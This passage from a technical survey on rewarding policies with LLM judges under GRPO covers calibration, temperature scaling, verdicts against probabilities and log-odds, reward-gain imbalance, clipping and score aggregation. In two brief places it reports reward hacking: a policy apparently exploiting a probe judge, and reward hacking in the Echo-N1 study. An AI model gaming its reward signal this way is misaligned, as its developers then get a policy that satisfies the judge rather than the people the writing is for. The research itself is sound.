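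Testing a judge against a single label also exaggerates its errors. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with human annotators and found that the models disagreed with people mostly on texts where people also disagreed with each other. Such texts can be common. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people rated each chatbot response, and all five agreed on only about 25% of the responses.

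### What each kind of label teaches

A model can learn what share of readers would accept a note even if each training label is only one randomly chosen reader's yes (1) or no (0). As with Ren and colleagues' classifier, the best output is the fraction of 1s among similar examples, so the model should output 0.7 for a note that 70% of readers accept. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Judging with Confidence* for judges that state a probability and receive a squared-error or logarithmic reward.

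The meaning of the probability depends on who provides the labels. If one person labels everything, the model learns that person's standard. If each label is the majority vote of five readers, the model learns the probability that a majority says yes. For a note that 70% of readers accept, that probability is 84%, and it approaches 100% as the panel grows. Majority labels therefore teach a model to be more confident than the split among individual readers justifies.

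Developers can also train on the shares themselves, which are less noisy but require several labels per example. Li and colleagues compared the two options for judges that choose between two responses. Using 50,000 labels for each judge, they trained one on 50,000 pairs with a single label each and another on 5,000 pairs with ten labels each. For Gemma-2-9B, the mean squared error against the true share was 0.076 with single labels and 0.097 with shares. However, they trained the first judge by reinforcement learning and the second by imitation, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. The labels also came from copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash playing different personas, not from people.

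A model trained on graded labels learns to predict a degree. If the target is the average rating on a scale from 0 to 1, both squared error and cross-entropy train the model to output that average. Pavlick and Tetreault point out that an average doesn't distinguish a sentence that everyone finds neutral from one that divides readers. To capture that difference, the model has to predict how many readers would choose each rating.

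Training on labels that follow a definite standard, such as the surname rule, teaches a model to estimate the probability that a response does in fact meet the standard. The pseudo-labels of Ren and colleagues don't teach any such probability, because they record only whether the prompt contained the constraint.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

If scores are calibrated, about 70% of the responses scored 0.7 satisfy the constraint. If the score represents the share of readers who would say a response satisfies the constraint, calibration means that about 70% of randomly chosen readers say so for responses scored 0.7. A score that represents how fully a response satisfies the constraint needs a different test, such as a comparison with average ratings.

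Suppose a judge scores 20 notes for formality, and one reader checks each note.

| Judge's score | Notes | Reader says yes | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |

The judge is overconfident only when it gives 0.9. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups the scores into bins and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of notes in each bin:

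$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{observed share}_b - \text{average score}_b\big|$$

Here it is 10/20 × 0.2 = 0.10. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each score $p_i$ and its outcome $y_i$, which is 1 or 0:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

For these notes, the Brier score is 4.5/20 = 0.225. Replacing every 0.9 with 0.7 would reduce the ECE to 0 and the Brier score to 0.205.

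A low ECE can be misleading. A judge that gave every note 0.55, the overall share of yes answers, would also have an ECE of 0 but would be useless for choosing between notes. Its Brier score would be worse, at 0.2475. ECE also depends on how the scores are binned. Suppose notes scored 0.7 pass 90% of the time, and an equal number of notes scored 0.9 pass 70% of the time. If they all fall in one bin, the average score and the observed pass rate are both 0.8, so the errors cancel.

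Calibration can't show whether a score is the chance that a note is formal or the share of readers who would call it formal. Suppose a judge scores 100 notes at 0.7 and one reader checks each note. The judge is calibrated if about 70 notes get a yes. This will happen if all readers agree that 70 of the notes are formal and 30 are not, but also if 70% of readers would call each note formal. In the first case, a better judge could give the notes scores of 1 and 0 and reach a Brier score of 0. In the second, 0.7 is the best possible score for each note, and the Brier score can't fall below 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A developer needs several readers for each note to tell these cases apart.

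### Good rankings with bad probabilities

A judge that gave 0.52 to every formal note and 0.51 to every other note would rank them perfectly, but each probability would be off by about 0.5. The judge that gives every note 0.55 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't rank the notes at all. AUROC, a common measure of ranking, is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure overconfidence.

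Correcting the scale usually doesn't change the ranking. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, adjusted the ratings of four judges to match human ratings on five datasets. Of the 17 methods they tried, 14 brought the ratings significantly closer to the human ones, but the median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after. Many of the methods are designed to preserve the order of the ratings.

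### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling. It converts a probability $p$ to log-odds, divides by a constant $T$, and converts back:

$$p_T = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

A temperature above 1 moves every score toward 0.5, and one below 1 moves them away from it. At $T = 2$, for example, 0.99 becomes 0.91 and 0.76 becomes 0.64. Unlike the sampling temperature, this one adjusts a finished score. To choose $T$, a developer collects labels for some responses and picks the value that minimizes cross-entropy on those labels.

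The method has only one constant and leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so a judge that is too lenient about borderline notes will remain too lenient. Platt scaling can correct this leniency because it also adds a constant to the log-odds. If the judge is an open model, a developer can also use its internal activations. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) trains a linear model on those activations to minimize the Brier score.

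Adjusting a classifier's probabilities with a single constant can be enough to calibrate them. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, trained a 210-million-parameter classifier to decide whether an answer matches a reference answer. Its probabilities were already reasonably calibrated, and a temperature of 1.75, which lowers 0.99 to 0.93, made the calibration nearly perfect. The classifier was trained on about a million examples, labeled by another model that agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time.

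### How well calibrated are general judges?

General chat models do worse. Landesberg compared two ways of getting a judge's probability that response A was better than response B, using 490 pairs of responses. The table compares the average probability in each range with how often A was better.

| Range of probabilities | Stated: average | Stated: A better | Token: average | Token: A better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
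| 0–0.2 | 0.17 | 12% | 0.03 | 31% |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.29 | 41% | 0.31 | 57% |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.43 | 53% | 0.50 | 38% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.69 | 46% | 0.69 | 36% |
| 0.8–1 | 0.88 | 76% | 0.98 | 61% |

The mean error was 0.12 for the stated probabilities and 0.27 for the token probabilities. These figures give every range equal weight, unlike the ECE. Most token probabilities fell in the top or bottom range, where the errors were 0.37 and 0.29, so weighting by the number of pairs would probably raise their mean error. But the stated probabilities were partly out of order, which temperature scaling can't correct. A was better less often when the judge stated about 0.69 than when it stated about 0.43. The judge was also overconfident about its ratings of single responses, since only 74% of its 95% confidence intervals contained the correct value.

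Li and colleagues tested more methods on 1,000 pairs, again with simulated annotators. These are their results for Gemma-2-9B:

| Source of the probability | ECE | Brier score | Agreement with majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.118 | 0.162 | 77.7% |
| Stated after reasoning | 0.087 | 0.145 | 78.9% |
| Share of 10 votes | 0.140 | 0.155 | 78.5% |
| Share of 30 votes | 0.137 | 0.151 | 79.2% |
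| Token probability | 0.129 | 0.142 | 80.7% |
| Token probability, temperature-scaled | 0.083 | 0.122 | 80.7% |
| Judge trained on single labels | 0.088 | 0.095 | 87.1% |

Tripling the number of votes barely reduced the calibration error, so the error wasn't due to sampling noise. Temperature scaling reduced the error of the token probabilities by about a third without changing the judge's choices, and gave a slightly lower ECE than training the judge. The trained judge still had a much better Brier score, because it better predicted which response the annotators preferred. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the errors before any correction were larger, between 0.17 and 0.22, and temperature scaling reduced the error of the token probabilities from 0.21 to 0.15.

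Part of the overconfidence probably comes from how developers train chat models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that base models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that instruction tuning and training on human feedback make calibration worse even when accuracy improves. They also found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so anyone who uses one of these models as a judge has to measure its calibration independently.

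### Evidence on soft qualities

None of these tests measures calibration on soft constraints. Landesberg and Li and colleagues asked judges which of two responses was better, and Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues checked answers that are objectively right or wrong. A judge could do well on either task and still be badly calibrated on a soft constraint such as "formal tone".

The closest test may be that of Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*. They compared the probabilities that a judge gave to each possible rating with the ratings of individual people, using 14 sets of human judgments. Several concerned soft qualities, such as how natural or engaging a chatbot's reply was. Their distance measure is 0 when the two distributions are identical and about 0.83 when they don't overlap at all. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

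| Quality | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Dirichlet calibration | Human-Residual Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.492 | 0.426 | 0.376 | 0.379 |
| Engagingness | 0.411 | 0.385 | 0.345 | 0.321 |
| Fluency of summaries | 0.786 | 0.615 | 0.288 | 0.241 |
| Average of all 14 | 0.565 | 0.476 | 0.377 | 0.352 |

On fluency, the uncorrected judge's ratings showed almost no agreement with the human ratings. Temperature scaling helped only somewhat, probably because it can't change which rating is most likely. If the judge assigns the highest probability to a 3 where people give a 5, a higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly, but 3 remains the most likely rating. Dirichlet calibration can move probability from one rating to another, and Human-Residual Steering adjusts the judge's internal activations. Both need human ratings for each quality being judged, which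 makes them hard to apply to thousands of different constraints.

A judge's uncertainty also seems to predict poorly how much readers disagree. Wang and colleagues compared the spread of a judge's possible ratings with that of human ratings for 1,000 responses. The correlation was weak for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and absent for complexity and verbosity, the two qualities closest to style. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about emotion, which is close to tone. An uncorrected 0.7 for "warm but formal" is therefore weak evidence that 70% of readers would agree.

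### Recalibrating before adding scores

Temperature scaling never changes which response scores higher on a single constraint, but it can change which has the higher total when a developer adds scores for several constraints. Suppose one condolence note scores 0.99 for warmth and 0.50 for formality, and another scores 0.76 for both. The second note has the higher total, 1.52 to 1.49. Dividing the log-odds of each score by a temperature of 2 puts the first note ahead, 1.41 to 1.28.

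| Warmth and formality | Sum | Sum at $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.50 | 1.49 | 0.91 + 0.50 = 1.41 |
| 0.76 and 0.76 | 1.52 | 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28 |

The balanced note scores higher than the other note before temperature scaling but lower after it. Scaling lowers each of the balanced note's 0.76 probabilities by 0.12, but it lowers the other note's 0.99 by only 0.08 and leaves its 0.50 unchanged. The two notes switch order at a temperature of about 1.1, so even slight overconfidence can give the wrong note the higher reward.

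If the scores are calibrated, their sum is the expected number of constraints that the note satisfies, even if success on one constraint makes success on the other more likely. In the example, the balanced note is the better choice if the original scores are calibrated, and the other note is better if the scaled scores are. Checking which scores are calibrated requires labeled responses, ideally for each type of constraint, since a judge may be overconfident about warmth but not about formality. A temperature chosen before training may also stop fitting as the policy's responses change.

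## Verdicts, probabilities and log-odds compared as rewards

A developer can use the log-odds of a yes-or-no judge directly as a reward, convert them to a probability with $\sigma$, or reduce them to a verdict, which is 1 when the log-odds are above 0 and 0 otherwise. On a single constraint, log-odds and probabilities always rank responses in the same order. They can still train a policy differently, because GRPO's advantages depend on the distances between rewards as well as their order.

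Suppose a judge scores four condolence notes for a warm but formal tone.

| Note | Log-odds | Probability | Verdict | Advantage from log-odds | Advantage from probability | Advantage from verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 0.119 | 0 | −1.39 | −1.72 | −1.73 |
| B | 2 | 0.881 | 1 | −0.28 | +0.37 | +0.58 |
| C | 4 | 0.982 | 1 | +0.28 | +0.65 | +0.58 |
| D | 8 | 0.9997 | 1 | +1.39 | +0.70 | +0.58 |

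With verdicts, the update pushes the policy away from note A and equally toward the other three. With probabilities, the update is almost the same. With log-odds, the update makes note B less likely, even though the judge gives it an 88% chance of being acceptable, because the judge is far more confident about note D.

The temperature $T$ from the previous section connects the three scales. If $z$ is the log-odds, $\sigma(z/T)$ is the ordinary probability at $T = 1$ and approaches the verdict as $T$ goes to 0. At a high temperature, it is close to $1/2 + z/(4T)$, which is linear in $z$. GRPO subtracts the constant and divides out the slope, so a very high temperature has the same effect as using the log-odds as the reward.

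### Ties between verdicts

If all four notes pass, their verdicts tie and the group gives GRPO no learning signal. This happens more often as the policy improves. If a policy satisfies a constraint 90% of the time, with the same success rate on every prompt, all 16 responses in a group of 16 pass for about 19% of prompts. At a 98% success rate, this rises to 72%. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, drops such groups. Dropping them still doesn't show which response was better.

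Graded scores can break these ties. In *ARBOR* (2026), which trains search agents, adding rubric scores made the rewards differ in 32% to 42% of the groups where they had been identical. The effect was largest in groups where every attempt had failed. But a difference in reward helps only if it favors the better response, and sometimes a tie is correct. If four notes are equally warm and formal, none of them should get a higher reward for its tone.

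### Small differences and noise

Now suppose the judge gives the four notes probabilities of 0.93, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.94. The mean is 0.925 and the standard deviation is only 0.011, so the advantages are about 0.4, −1.3, −0.4 and 1.3. The gap in advantage between the best and worst notes is nearly as large as if one had met every constraint and the other none, even though the 0.03 difference in their probabilities might be due to something as minor as a comma.

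Verdicts can't produce this effect. In a group of eight with at least one pass and one failure, the standard deviation lies between 0.33 and 0.5. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that dividing by it therefore changes the scale by a factor of at most 1.51 between groups. In its experiments, models learn to recommend items, and one of the rewards is the share of people who named an item. With 40 people, the division can give an item that one person named the same advantage as an item that all 40 named. One training run with this reward became unstable after about 850 steps, but another, with a control on length, trained normally. The paper therefore treats the 40-fold amplification as a worst case.

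*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes the problem by splitting each reward into a true value and noise:

$$r_i = f_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Dividing by the standard deviation gives every group the same total spread, whether that spread comes from $f$ or from $\varepsilon$. When the true values are nearly equal, most of the spread is noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the resulting error in the update. Other things being equal, halving the standard deviation of the rewards quadruples the bound.

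The simplest remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. In the diversity experiments, which used a preference reward model, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 57.0% to 61.2% and on creative writing prompts from 61.1% to 68.1%. It made little difference with 0-or-1 rewards for mathematics. Without the division, however, the size of the updates again depends on the scale of the rewards, so log-odds that differ by 20 produce much larger updates than probabilities that differ by 0.2. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch avoids both problems, because one group of nearly identical scores hardly changes that standard deviation.

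Some score differences are consistent errors rather than random noise, so a policy can learn them. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reward models to score answers to "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Skywork, one of the preference models in the earlier checklist experiments, gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both won titles that year. It gave Jack Sock, who did not, −18.8. Viswanathan and colleagues call a model oversensitive if it gives different scores to equally good responses, and they show that a model can be oversensitive even if it ranks every good response above every bad one.

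They run the reward model several times with random parts of the network switched off, which shows how uncertain each score is. They then use that uncertainty to group the responses into clusters that share a reward. On IFEval and two mathematics benchmarks, training on the clustered rewards was never significantly worse than training on the original scores and was often much better. Viswanathan also led the work on checklist feedback, which averaged 25 ratings to get finer scores. The two results are compatible because averaging removes random noise but not a consistent preference, such as the one for Djokovic.

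### Saturation

Raising the log-odds from 0 to 4 raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.982, but raising them from 4 to 8 adds only 0.018, for a probability of 0.9997. This flattening near 0 and 1 is called saturation. With a single constraint, GRPO can widen the differences within a saturated group again when it divides by the group's standard deviation. With several constraints, saturation determines how much each one can contribute to the total.

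Suppose one note has log-odds of 8 for warmth and −1 for formality, and another has 2 for both.

| Note | Sum of log-odds | Sum of probabilities | Sum of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and −1 | 7 | 1.27 | 1 |
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 1.76 | 2 |

When log-odds are summed, high confidence that a response is warm more than makes up for a probable failure on formality. Summing probabilities prevents this, because no constraint can contribute more than 1. A sum of calibrated probabilities also gives the expected number of constraints met, which a sum of log-odds does not.

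Probabilities produce ties again when they are extremely saturated. Above log-odds of about 17, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probability to exactly 1, and even below that, the differences may be too small to be useful. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports an experiment where this may have happened. The researchers trained policies on science questions, using either written verdicts or probabilities from a probe, a small linear classifier that reads a judge model's internal activations. GPT-4o then scored the trained policies on 100 questions.

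| Reward | Average reward late in training | Standard deviation within groups | Policy's final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts, 8-billion-parameter judge | 0.706 | 0.102 | 0.594 |
| Probabilities, probe on the same judge | 1.000 | 0.0005 | 0.506 |
| Probabilities, probe on a 1.7-billion-parameter judge | 0.911 | 0.032 | 0.643 |

The untrained policy scored 0.232. The larger probe had agreed with GPT-4o better than the other two judges on a fixed set of responses, but it produced the worst of the three policies. The researchers suggest that its rewards were too saturated to rank the responses within a group. But its average reward was 1.000 while the policy's final score was 0.506, so the probe was also accepting many responses that GPT-4o rejected. The policy may have learned to exploit the probe, which would have caused the saturation. The reward statistics come from only eight groups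 of four responses, and the confidence intervals of the final scores overlap.

### Reward gain

Even without saturation, giving constraints equal weights doesn't give them equal influence. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, study this with judges that score each constraint by its log-odds. They define the reward gain of constraint $k$ as the gap between its average score $D_k$ on responses that satisfy it ($Y_k = 1$) and on responses that don't ($Y_k = 0$):

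$$\Delta_k = (\text{mean of } D_k \text{ when } Y_k = 1) - (\text{mean of } D_k \text{ when } Y_k = 0)$$

Suppose a condolence note should mention the colleague's father, be warm and be formal. A judge gives these average log-odds:

| Constraint | Satisfied | Not satisfied | Reward gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the father | 8 | −4 | 12 |
| Warm | 4 | −2 | 6 |
| Formal | 1 | −2 | 3 |

If the reward is the mean of the three scores, mentioning the father typically adds 4 to it and a formal tone adds only 1. The policy has four times as much incentive to mention the father because the judge is more certain about it, although nobody decided that it was more important. Explicit weights don't solve the problem, because a constraint's actual influence is its weight multiplied by its gain.

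Switching to verdicts would equalize the gains only if the judge made no mistakes. A verdict's gain is the judge's pass rate on responses that satisfy the constraint minus its pass rate on responses that don't. This gain is 1 for a perfect judge and less than 1 for any other judge.

Fan and colleagues measured gains on PointRubric, a dataset from the small-judge paper. Its training set has 417 questions, each with four responses and six criteria. GPT-4o labeled which criteria each response satisfies. A human auditor checked a sample of the labels and agreed with about 91% of them, with mandatory criteria given more weight. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gain averaged 22.0 for log-odds (standard deviation 9.3) and 0.71 for verdicts (standard deviation 0.37). Relative to the average, the gain varied slightly more for verdicts than for log-odds. Some of this variation is chance, because each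 estimate uses only the four responses in a group.

### Three parts of a reward difference

Fan and colleagues split the difference in reward between two responses into three parts. Let $S_i$ be the number of constraints that response $i$ satisfies, $K$ the total number of constraints and $\bar\Delta$ the average gain. Let $\varepsilon_{ik}$ be the residual, the amount by which a score differs from the judge's average for responses with the same label. Then

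$$R_i - R_j = \underbrace{\frac{\bar\Delta\,(S_i - S_j)}{K}}_{\text{base signal}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\Delta_k - \bar\Delta)(Y_{ik} - Y_{jk})}_{\text{gain imbalance}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\varepsilon_{ik} - \varepsilon_{jk})}_{\text{residuals}}$$

A note that is warm and formal but doesn't mention the father should get a higher reward than a cold, casual note that does, because it satisfies two constraints instead of one. The average gain is 7.

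| Part | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Base signal | 7 × (2 − 1) / 3 | +2.33 |
| Gain imbalance | [(6 − 7) + (3 − 7) − (12 − 7)] / 3 | −3.33 |
| Residuals, if every score is typical | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | −1.00 |

The cold note wins because it satisfies the constraint with the largest gain. The warm note would win if the judge gave its warmth 8.5 instead of the usual 4, because the residuals would then add 1.5 and bring the total to +0.5.

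The imbalance can also help. If the better note mentions the father and is warm, while the other is only formal, the imbalance adds 2.67 to the same base signal. With Mistral as the judge, log-odds correctly ordered 99.0% of the PointRubric pairs in which the imbalance favored the better response, but 86.4% of those in which it favored the worse one.

#### Why equal gains don't help

Rescaling the scores so that every constraint had the same gain made the rankings worse, even with the correct labels, which a developer wouldn't have during training. For each constraint, Fan and colleagues subtracted the average score of unsatisfied responses and divided by the gain. The share of PointRubric groups that Mistral's log-odds ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, and with probabilities it fell from 74.6% to 71.7%. Qwen3.6-27B, a stronger judge, showed similar declines.

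This happens because the division also rescales the residuals. Before the division, a chance deviation of 2 in the log-odds has the same effect on the reward for every constraint. Afterwards, it counts as 2/12 = 0.17 for mentioning the father but 2/3 = 0.67 for formality, so the judge's least reliable scores gain the most influence.

The decline for log-odds is probably exaggerated because some criteria were left unscaled. If all the responses in a group satisfied a criterion, or none did, there was no gain to divide by, so the criterion kept its original scores. The reward then mixed criteria with a typical gap of 1 and criteria in unscaled log-odds, whose differences within the group were entirely residual. This affected 114 of the 417 PointRubric groups and 444 of the 565 groups in RubricHub-6, a second dataset, where the result for Qwen's log-odds fell from 37.0% to 22.0%. Probabilities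 give a fairer test because they are already between 0 and 1, and the decline for them was 5.5 points.

### Clipping to two centers

Fan and colleagues instead limit how much any single score can contribute. Their method sorts all the log-odds in a group, across responses and constraints. It tries every split of the sorted list into a low and a high cluster and picks the one that leaves scores closest to the median of their own cluster. The two medians become the limits. The method raises any score below the lower limit to that limit and reduces any score above the upper limit to that limit. It needs no labels and finds new limits for every group.

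For example, a judge might give three notes the log-odds below. The best split puts −9, −6 and −5 in the low cluster and 3, 7 and 20 in the high one, so the limits are −6 and 7.

| Note | Warm | Formal | Mean | Clipped scores | Mean after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 3 | 5 | 7 and 3 | 5 |
| B | 20 | −5 | 7.5 | 7 and −5 | 1 |
| C | −9 | −6 | −7.5 | −6 and −6 | −6 |

Without clipping, a single extreme score puts note B first, but clipping puts note A first. Verdicts and probabilities would also put A first here, but clipped log-odds keep the difference between 3 and 7, which verdicts erase and probabilities shrink to 0.05.

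#### Ranking results

To compare the scales, Fan and colleagues ranked the responses in each group by average score and checked whether the ranking matched the number of criteria each response satisfied. Each group in RubricHub-6 has six responses and 16 criteria. GPT-6 Astra wrote the responses, and a model supplied the labels. The table shows the percentage of groups in which the whole order was correct.

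| Score | PointRubric, Mistral-7B | PointRubric, Qwen3.6-27B | RubricHub-6, Mistral-7B | RubricHub-6, Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 31.4 | 62.8 | 2.3 | 17.2 |
| Probability | 74.6 | 85.1 | 13.5 | 36.1 |
| Log-odds | 75.3 | 84.9 | 14.9 | 37.0 |
| Clipped log-odds | 77.2 | 85.4 | 16.1 | 42.1 |

Verdicts do so badly largely because a tie between two responses that satisfy different numbers of criteria counts as an error. A stronger judge narrows the gap. On PointRubric, Qwen picked a best response 95.0% of the time with verdicts and 96.6% with probabilities. A perfect judge's verdicts would always give the correct order, since responses are ranked by how many criteria they satisfy.

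Probabilities and log-odds perform nearly equally well as rewards, even though between 57% and 94% of the probabilities were above 0.98 or below 0.02. Small differences between these extreme scores are enough to break a tie between verdicts, and they usually broke it correctly, but they can rarely reverse a wrong order. When Mistral's verdicts ranked a PointRubric pair the wrong way round, its probabilities never corrected the mistake, while clipped log-odds did so 19% of the time.

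These results are weaker evidence against the worry about noise than they seem. The comparison ignores pairs of responses that satisfy the same number of criteria, so it can't penalize a score that differs between equally good responses. The PointRubric responses were also written to differ in quality, one to satisfy every criterion and another to fail most of them. Responses sampled from a single policy would probably be more alike.

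Clipped log-odds ranked more groups correctly than unclipped log-odds, by margins ranging from 2 of the 417 groups in PointRubric, with Qwen as the judge, to 29 of the 565 in RubricHub-6. On the test part of PointRubric, where the correct order gives extra weight to mandatory criteria, clipping raised Mistral's result from 75.8% to 80.2%, but unclipped log-odds did slightly better with Qwen (81.6% against 81.0%). Most of the benefit comes from the upper limit. Clipping with only that limit ranked 1,004 groups correctly across both judges and datasets, compared with 1,007 when the lower limit was also used.

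A further test by Fan and colleagues shows that verdicts lose so much because their cut-off at 0 discards useful distinctions among both accepted and rejected responses. When they replaced every positive log-odds value with 0, Mistral's result on PointRubric fell to 32.4%, about the same as with verdicts, so its useful distinctions were mostly among responses it accepted. Replacing the negative values had a similar effect for Qwen on RubricHub-6, lowering the result to 19.7%, which shows that Qwen's useful distinctions were mostly among responses it rejected.

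#### Training results

Fan and colleagues then used three of the scales as rewards to train Mistral-7B with GRPO. Qwen3.6-27B was the judge. The training prompts were writing tasks with 31 or 32 criteria, and the policy wrote eight responses to each prompt. They trained three policies with each reward and tested them on WritingBench, which uses a separate model to rate the writing, in this case from 10 to 100.

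| Reward | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 43.3 |
| Log-odds | 45.8 |
| Probability | 48.5 |
| Clipped log-odds | 52.2 |

For each reward, the scores of the three trained policies had a standard deviation of at most 0.42, so the gaps between rewards are unlikely to be due to chance in training. Clipping helped much more here than in the ranking tests. Probabilities also clearly beat log-odds, although the two had ranked responses about equally well. This is probably because the ranking tests measure only the order of the scores, while GRPO also uses the size of the differences between them. One extreme log-odds value among 31 criteria can give a response a large advantage even if it leaves the order unchanged.

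The published results include no policy trained on verdicts alone, so they don't show how much a graded reward adds, and the ranking results can't show this either. Verdicts might have worked nearly as well as probabilities, or even better, because eight responses judged on more than 30 criteria will seldom all satisfy the same number, and because verdicts limit the influence of each criterion just as clipping does.

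### Verdicts and probabilities for correct answers

*Crossing the Reward Bridge* compares verdicts and probabilities as training rewards on exam questions with reference answers. The reward is either the judge's verdict on whether a solution matches the reference or the probability it assigns to a match. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics and on college questions from at least 48 subjects, using a 72-billion-parameter judge and a 7-billion-parameter judge trained to imitate it. They repeated this with three algorithms related to GRPO. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

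| Algorithm and judge | Mathematics: verdict | Mathematics: probability | Many subjects: verdict | Many subjects: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, 72B | 62.7 | 62.3 | 26.6 | 30.3 |
| REINFORCE, 7B | 62.5 | 62.2 | 27.3 | 31.2 |
| REINFORCE++, 72B | 61.6 | 61.2 | 30.3 | 28.8 |
| REINFORCE++, 7B | 62.0 | 61.3 | 29.1 | 29.0 |
| RLOO, 72B | 61.6 | 62.4 | 28.4 | 30.6 |
| RLOO, 7B | 63.0 | 62.9 | 28.1 | 30.0 |

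In mathematics, verdicts did slightly better in five of the six comparisons. The researchers suggest that it is easy to judge whether mathematical answers match, so the judge's probabilities are nearly always close to 0 or 1 and the two rewards are almost the same. On the college questions, where matches are harder to judge, probabilities did better than verdicts by 1.9 to 3.9 points with REINFORCE and RLOO. With REINFORCE++, verdicts did better by 1.5 points with one judge and 0.1 with the other. The choice of algorithm mattered about as much as the choice of reward, since the best policy trained on verdicts reached 30.3% and the best trained on probabilities reached 31.2%.

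The paper's introduction says that soft rewards scale better than rule-based verdicts, but its scaling experiment used verdicts from the 7-billion-parameter judge. The policy trained with these verdicts on 100,000 examples scored 35.0% on the college questions, the highest result in the paper. So verdicts from a good judge can keep improving a policy as the data grows.

The researchers also tried a graded reward without a judge, based on how many words the response and the reference had in common. Training on it with REINFORCE lowered the mathematics score from the untrained model's 43.4% to 41.7%, whereas checking only whether the reference appeared in the response raised it to 57.2%. The finer scale didn't help because word overlap is a poor measure of whether an answer is correct.

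### From correct answers to tone

Probabilities helped on the college questions, where the judge is often unsure, as it is with tone. But each question has a reference answer, so the judge's doubt is about a fact that an expert could settle. With tone, some of the doubt comes from disagreement among readers, and a reward based on the share who answer "yes" would favor notes that nearly everyone accepts. A developer may want that, but exam accuracy doesn't measure whether it improves the writing. The exam experiments also differ in normalizing rewards over a whole batch, which protects against the amplified noise that a single GRPO group can produce.

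Results are mixed for tasks closer to tone. Ren and colleagues' policy did slightly worse when verdicts replaced the classifier's probabilities. In *Echo-N1* (2025), which trains models for empathetic conversation, discrete rewards from a scalar reward model produced better policies than continuous rewards did, and reward hacking began later. However, that reward model estimated the probability that a response was better than a reference response, not the probability that it satisfied a constraint.

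People who label soft qualities may also find it easier to give a yes or no than a grade. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) argues that annotators apply a five-point scale differently from one another, and that "concise" is easier to separate from "not concise" than from "very concise". They trained a reward model on yes-or-no labels taken from written feedback, leaving out the 13.8% of judgments that a principle was only partly fulfilled. The reward they derive from the model is its log-odds, so a developer can train on binary labels without using binary rewards.

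A compromise is to use a few grades. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, recommends at least three, such as 0, 0.5 and 1 for a criterion that a response fails, partly meets or fully meets. Cole worries that verdicts hide any change that doesn't cross the cut-off. If training moved all the failing notes from nearly formal to crude, a monitor that tracked only verdicts would show no change. Cole constructed 14 changes of this kind, which moved a judge's scores away from or toward the cut-off. Three grades revealed all 14, while verdicts revealed none. This is evidence about monitoring, since Cole didn't test whether three grades train a better policy.

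Grades would also remove some of the noise in the earlier example. If every probability above 0.75 became a 1, the notes with 0.91 to 0.94 would tie, and their differences in tone would not affect the GRPO update. But two notes with 0.74 and 0.76 would differ by half a point, so noise would change the rewards less often but by a larger amount.

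## Combining scores across several constraints

GRPO needs one reward per response, so a developer who scores a response on several constraints has to combine the scores. Researchers call this step aggregation. The aggregation rule determines whether a good score on one constraint can make up for a bad score on another.

Suppose a condolence note should mention the colleague's father, be warm and be formal. A judge estimates the probability that each of three notes meets each requirement, as shown below. Note C refers only to "your family's sorrow", so the judge gives it a low probability of mentioning the father.

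| Note | Mentions the father | Warm | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

### Five rules

Let $p_1, \dots, p_n$ be the scores and $w_1, \dots, w_n$ the weights. The developer treats mentioning the father as essential and gives that constraint a weight of 3 and each of the others a weight of 1. In the last row, $g$ is 1 if every essential constraint scores at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

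| Rule | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i$ | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
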